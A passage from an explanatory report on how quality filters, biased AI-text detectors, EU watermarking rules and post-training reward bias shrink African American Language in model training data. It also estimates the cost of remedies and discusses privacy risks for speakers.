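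The AAL and WME texts in this comparison came from different datasets, so differences in topic or length could explain part of the gap. *Style as a Confound* (2026) makes this objection to most research on non-native writers, and instead compares the same academic papers before and after professional editing. A similar test for AAL would use human-written texts with matching content in both varieties. It could also draw on the dataset behind *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), in which Black American annotators judged human-written and model-written texts in both AAL and mainstream English.

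Until someone runs such a test, the figures for Desklib and E5-small are a reason for caution about using those tools on short, informal text, but they do not give a general error rate for AAL.

### A detector as one more filter

A detector's bias fits into the simple model in the same way as a quality filter's. Suppose a detector wrongly discards 20% of human dialect text and 5% of human standard text. It keeps 80% of one and 95% of the other, so for human text

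*r* = 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84.

The detector also raises the human share by removing machine text, which helps the dialect. Suppose it catches 80% of machine text in each variety, and the remaining text then passes through a quality filter with *r* = 0.8. The table gives the dialect's long-run share of the training data, relative to its original share. The "unbiased" detector discards 5% of human text in each variety.

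| Human share of new text | No detector | Unbiased detector | Biased detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 58% | 49% |
| 50% | 67% | 77% | 65% |
| 70% | 74% | 79% | 66% |

When machines write 90% of the new text, even the biased detector is well worth using. When people write half of it, the detector removes most of the machine text but leaves the dialect slightly worse off than with no detector. When people write 70%, the dialect ends up eight percentage points worse off. A developer therefore can't judge a detector by its overall accuracy, and has to know roughly how much of the new text is machine-written.

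The table also assumes that the detector catches machine-written dialect as often as machine-written standard text. If it missed more of the machine-written dialect, as Desklib did, the dialect's measured share would be higher, but less of it would come from people.

Records can reduce the damage by letting a developer exempt text of known human origin, such as documented interviews and old archives, from the detector. The detector's errors then affect only the remaining text. Setting a separate cutoff for each dialect, as in recalibration, could also make the detector discard human text at the same rate across dialects. But a more lenient cutoff would let more machine-written dialect through, and the developer would need labeled human dialect text to set the cutoffs.

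### Marking rules in late 2026

The main legal pressure for watermarks comes from the European Union. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a form that software can detect. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*. The duty also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

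The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments that entered into force six days earlier gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking requirement. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that this transition period has ended. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

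A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. The European Commission published the final version on June 10, 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that don't sign must still show that their own methods meet the law's requirements. About 190 companies and organizations had signed by the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency (Hamit, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, 2026).

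The law treats these machine-readable marks separately from the labels that readers see. A publisher must visibly label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has substantively reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news site that meets both conditions could publish machine-written articles without a visible label, and a developer would have to rely on the watermark to identify them.

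Plain text is the hardest case because it has no file to carry a signed record. Anthropic has gone furthest in public, listing text watermarks for 19 Claude models by early December 2026. These include several released before the August deadline, although the marks are less reliable in some older models. Google DeepMind had tested a text version of its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot by 2024. OpenAI joined C2PA and agreed to use SynthID in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. OpenAI's commitments are weaker evidence about plain text, since C2PA's Content Credentials attach to files and SynthID also has versions for images, audio and video.

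Watermarking still leaves a gap for short posts. According to a Euractiv report relayed in Uuk's newsletter, a co-chair of the code's drafting says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The drafters set that threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and much written AAL is shorter.

Partial marking would also help less than it might seem. Suppose people write half of the new text, and marks let a developer remove 30% of the machine text without discarding any human text. With a quality filter of *r* = 0.8, the dialect's resting point rises only from 67% to 70%. If people instead write a tenth of the new text, it rises from 29% to 35%. Removing all the machine text would raise it only to 80% in either case.

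None of this helps much with text that is already online. Companies do not have to label content from before August 2, 2026, and more than three and a half years of chatbot output had accumulated by then, most of it without a watermark. To identify machine text from that period, developers have to rely on detectors and whatever records exist.

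## What do these defenses cost, and what do they leave unprotected?

Keeping more text in a dialect as rare on the web as AAL probably does little harm to a model's quality. The burden on people is greater, because speakers have to collect, label and check text in every round, and heavy use of a small collection can expose the people whose words are in it. These defenses also protect only the training data, so the later steps that turn a raw language model into a chatbot can still remove the dialect from what the model writes.

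### Does looser filtering make models worse?

Filters keep developers from using computing power on poor text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filters still help when computing power is plentiful. They trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of random Common Crawl samples, which ranged from about 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, they tried five filters that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text.

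Small models generally did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered text after enough passes. A 330-million-parameter model even ended up better when the researchers tripled its data by adding pages with their words in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to keep poor text from interfering with what it learns from good text.

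The study measured quality as loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written texts. All three consist mostly of standard prose, which should have favored the filtered versions, but models trained on the unfiltered text had lower loss. The study included no dialect test, so it doesn't show whether the models also became better at African American Language (AAL).

For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that unfiltered text would beat text passed through a common set of filters only at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, so developers have good reason to keep filtering. But a quota doesn't require them to stop, and the earlier example replaced only 86 documents in 100,000. Quality seems likely to drop noticeably only if the floor is very high, such as one that forces the developer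 to accept nearly every page labeled AAL.

### The price of a looser toxicity filter

Keeping more text that a toxicity filter would remove risks making a model generate more toxic text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that developers may have to choose between a model that generates less toxic text and one that is better at recognizing toxic text. Fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples, reduced the effects of filtering but did not remove them.

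Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether that choice looks different once developers have also trained a model to behave well. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum that they treated as almost entirely toxic. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data. The table shows how toxic the models' continuations of test prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

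| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model writes. Training on 4chan data made the raw model more toxic but made each treatment work better. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Strong steering reduced the toxicity score to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

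4chan posts are a poor stand-in for AAL, most of which should carry far less risk. Annotators found 29% of C4's human-written AAL inappropriate. Even at that rate, the inappropriate text in a 1% AAL quota would make up only 0.3% of the training data, though nearly a third of its AAL. Any harm might therefore appear mainly when the model generates AAL, where a general toxicity test would probably miss it.

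The experiment also used Perspective to score toxicity, though earlier research had questioned that detector's ratings of AAL. Steering a model away from "toxicity" could lower its score partly by making it avoid AAL. Li and colleagues did not test for this.

Developers need not loosen every safety filter. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text about biological threats gave models lasting protection against acquiring that knowledge, while filtering for toxicity seemed to offer no lasting protection. The paper suggests this is because a model needs precise knowledge to help with a weapon but not to be rude. Developers could therefore keep strict filters for dangerous technical knowledge, which should remove little AAL, and rely more on later training to control toxicity.

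### What speakers' work would cost

Nobody appears to have published the cost of auditing a dialect in a training corpus, so the table gives a rough estimate. It counts only wages, at $15 an hour. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) paid speakers of AAL $10 to $15 an hour to rate chatbots in *Finding A Voice*. The table's reading and writing speeds are assumptions.

| Task | Assumed speed | Hours | Wages |
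|---|---|---|---|
| Three people each check a sample of 400 documents | 2 minutes per document | 40 | $600 |
| One person checks all 447,032 AAL documents in C4 without the block list | 2 minutes per document | 14,900 | $224,000 |
| Speakers write 220 million words | 500 words per hour | 440,000 | $6.6 million |

The last row is the amount of AAL needed to offset a filter with *r* = 0.8 in a corpus of a trillion words. A developer who wants fresh text needs that amount again every round. Checking a sample takes so little work that developers can repeat it each year, even for a dozen regional varieties.

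Developers pay nothing for most of the text they use. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that, at conservative wages, producing the text in a training set would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They also cite a report that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A company with that kind of budget could afford all three items in the table, but most community groups could not.

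Finding suitable people may be harder than paying them. Finch and colleagues recruited students at one university who had grown up around AAL and still used it often. After some dropped out, 12 people rated text and 8 rated speech. An annual audit would need speakers of different ages and regions, some with training in linguistics.

Zaghouani describes the work in 12 guidelines for building dialect collections with help from language models. Native speakers and other experts review model-assisted material before its release and record disagreements as possible signs of variation. They also list words, spellings and constructions typical of the dialect, so that software can count them in each release and flag any decline. Reviewers check function words, verb forms and conversational markers especially closely, because standard forms tend to slip in there.

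Zaghouani offers automatic counts in answer to the objection that community review cannot scale. The guidelines draw on existing research and a case study of Arabic dialects, but they have not been tested in an experiment or tried by people who build such collections. Zaghouani acknowledges that some teams will lack the resources to follow them and asks well-funded projects to share tools and templates. For a web corpus, speakers can realistically review a random sample, but usually not every document.

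### Who should do the work?

Jarvis and colleagues argue that low-resource communities, meaning those with little text online or little money for data and computing, may use models to produce text in their own language because human text costs too much. In their view, this keeps the language visible but raises the machine-written share of its text where human text is already scarce.

The paper recommends that governments, policymakers and universities build protected collections of text known to come from people. It also calls for research into training methods that reduce the damage from synthetic data, and for better ways to detect synthetic text and model collapse, though it warns against relying on detectors alone.

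The paper's own experiment is preliminary. The researchers used GPT-2, which is mainly an English model, to score how predictable sentences in several languages were before and after mixing in generated sentences. The mixtures were more predictable, and the languages' scores overlapped more. But the researchers didn't train a new model on the mixtures, and the largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which are not the languages with the least text.

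The paper also sets out opposing views. Enough human text might stabilize the models, and the widening gap between communities might come from unequal resources rather than collapse. Repeated learning could even be useful. In experiments where each person learns an invented language from the previous learner, the language becomes more regular and easier to learn, but it can also lose distinctions. AAL would become simpler but less expressive if it lost the difference between "she be working late," which describes a habit, and "she working late," which describes what is happening now.

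Jarvis and colleagues say that low-resource and marginalized communities are responsible for protecting their own data as far as possible, because others may not share their goals. That is a good reason for speakers to control their data, but a weaker reason for them to pay for protecting it. When a developer's filter causes the loss, the developer should pay for the repair. Under Zaghouani's guidelines, speakers have a say in what a collection contains, how annotators label it and who may use it, and a developer could still fund a collection run this way.

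### Privacy, consent and profiling

Scarce text carries a particular privacy risk. Jarvis and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to memorize under-represented data more. Weighting that data heavily and training on it repeatedly would add to that tendency. An interview may mention relatives, employers and neighborhoods, so a model that repeats a passage could identify the speaker even without a name. Details such as age and hometown make a reserve a more trustworthy record of a dialect but also make its speakers easier to identify.

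People may also object to how others use their words. Finch and colleagues used a short clip from an interview in CORAAL, the public collection of AAL speech, to give their chatbot a similar voice. Someone who agreed to take part in language research may not have expected their voice to become a model for a chatbot's.

Zaghouani recommends clear ownership, restricted access to sensitive material, a way for people to opt out and, where suitable, a share of the benefits. Opting out can only partly work. The developer can delete an interview before the next round, but earlier models will already have learned from it, and their output may be on the web. A fixed quota also makes refusals a problem for the developer, who must replace every text that speakers withhold.

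A better dialect identifier would help developers count AAL, but someone else could use it to guess a writer's race. The guess would often be wrong, since some African Americans don't speak AAL and some people of other backgrounds do. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models matched speakers of AAL with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English, even when the prompts didn't mention race.

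Removing dialect from training data would not reliably prevent models from being used to infer someone's group from their language. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of nine existing models as they answered reasoning problems, and it could tell whether a problem was in AAL or WME at least 99% of the time. Models trained on today's filtered corpora can thus already distinguish the two, so additional AAL text would improve that ability little. Limits on using language to infer someone's group would address the danger more directly.

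### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

A chatbot that understands AAL doesn't have to reply in it. Finch and colleagues tested AAL replies on 100 machine-written conversations, 20 for each of five uses such as healthcare, education and customer service. They had Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's lines in AAL at three strengths, and compared these versions with one in WME. Twelve student raters used five-point scales for qualities such as warmth, trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role.

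The WME version scored best throughout, with especially clear leads in trustworthiness and suitability. Scores generally fell as the amount of AAL rose. At the highest strength, models respelled more than three words per turn to suggest pronunciation, and the researchers think this exaggeration helped make the replies unpopular. Raters also said most models sounded like a young man, although the instructions described a middle-aged woman.

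In the spoken version, an African American voice reading WME scored higher than a standard American voice on the conversational qualities. When the wording included a little AAL, the African American voice still scored higher than the standard one on warmth, similarity to the rater and willingness to engage.

These results don't show that speakers object to chatbots using AAL in general. The raters were few, came from one university and judged other people's conversations without using the chatbots themselves. The imitations they judged came from 2024 models. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Black American participants found AAL output about as authentic as transcripts of real speech when researchers gave models suitable instructions and examples. Participants in that study, which included a survey of 104 Black Americans, wanted to choose when a model uses AAL. They tended to prefer mainstream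 English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAL in informal ones.

Even when the dialect is authentic, its speakers may not want a model to use it. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) warn in *Not Like Us, Hunty* that chatbots that adapt to their users may appropriate ways of speaking that come from the experience of marginalized groups.

A preference for replies in WME is no reason to filter AAL out of the training data, since the model still has to understand people who write in AAL. But a chatbot that follows this preference will add little AAL to the web, so most of the dialect text for later rounds has to come from people.

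### Gaps that remain after the data is protected

More dialect text in pretraining may not close the gap in understanding. The table gives Yang's measurements for each stage of building and using a model.

| Stage | Measurement | Result for AAL compared with WME |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into tokens | Tokens per word in tweets | 0.07 more on average |
| Pretraining | Prediction loss on matched reasoning problems | 0.56 higher per token, or about 75% higher perplexity |
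| Post-training | Scores from ten reward models | Eight favored one dialect, but which one depended on the task |
| Use | Accuracy on matched reasoning problems | 3.1 percentage points lower |

Changing the tokenizer would be a simple remedy if token splits caused the whole problem. Yang tested whether they do by making nine models read text one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. But the models were trained on ordinary tokens, so the test doesn't show how a model trained on single characters would perform.

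The higher prediction loss is what we would expect if models had seen too little AAL, and a larger share of AAL in training might reduce it. Yang trained no models, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap this would close. Every model family that Yang tested, including recent systems such as GPT-5.5, reasoned less well when the problem was in AAL.

In post-training, which takes place after a chatbot's model has learned from web text, a reward model scores possible answers and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward models on paired AAL and WME texts. The reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for AAL texts, and they often scored AAL below WME.

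Yang's results look less consistent, but the main test changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, so it is weak evidence about whether a reward model penalizes an answer in AAL. When Yang scored single words as answers, words found only in the dialect texts got higher scores than words found only in the WME texts. Mire and colleagues' results on whole texts are more relevant to what a chatbot learns to write, though a scoring bias isn't enough to predict how much dialect the finished chatbot will produce.

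### How post-training can shrink the next round's dialect share

A common form of post-training raises the average reward while penalizing the chatbot for drifting too far from the original model. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the dialect one lower by *Δ*. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the dialect answer relative to the standard one by

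*e*^(−*Δ*/*β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If *Δ* is half of *β*, the odds fall to 61% of their original value. If *Δ* is twice *β*, they fall to 14%. With a low *β*, even a slight bias can remove most of the dialect. Example answers written only in WME, or an instruction to sound professional, could have a similar effect without any biased reward model.

In the simple model of repeated filtering, let *s* be the dialect's share of model output divided by its share of the training data. Suppose a quota holds the training share at *p*₀ in every round. The dialect's share of the next collection, before filtering, is then

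[*h* + (1 − *h*) · *s*] · *p*₀.

| Human share of new text (*h*) | *s* | Dialect share of the next collection, relative to *p*₀ | Fraction of that dialect text written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 55% | 91% |
| 10% | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 19% | 53% |

With 10% human text and *s* = 0.1, the dialect loses four-fifths of its share of new text even though the developer has met the quota. The loss does not compound as long as the quota holds and *h* and *s* stay the same, but it makes the quota harder to fill. A developer who keeps 30% of the collection, including every dialect document, could reach at most 63% of *p*₀ without copying.

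One advantage of a low *s* is that the remaining dialect text is more likely to come from people. If half of the new text is human, the human fraction of the dialect text rises from 50% to 91% as *s* falls. Training a chatbot to write more AAL would raise the dialect's measured share but fill the quota with imitations. If speakers prefer replies in WME, a low *s* may be acceptable, as long as the developer can collect enough human text.

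No published study appears to have measured *s* before and after post-training. A developer could do so by giving both versions of a model the same requests, some in AAL and some in WME, and counting dialect features in the replies. AAL speakers could also rate the answers used to train the reward model, so that it learns when they want replies in AAL.

A quota corrects only the training data of the developer who uses it. In the example with 10% human text and *s* = 0.1, another developer who collects the same pages without a quota would have 19% of the dialect's original share before applying any filter.
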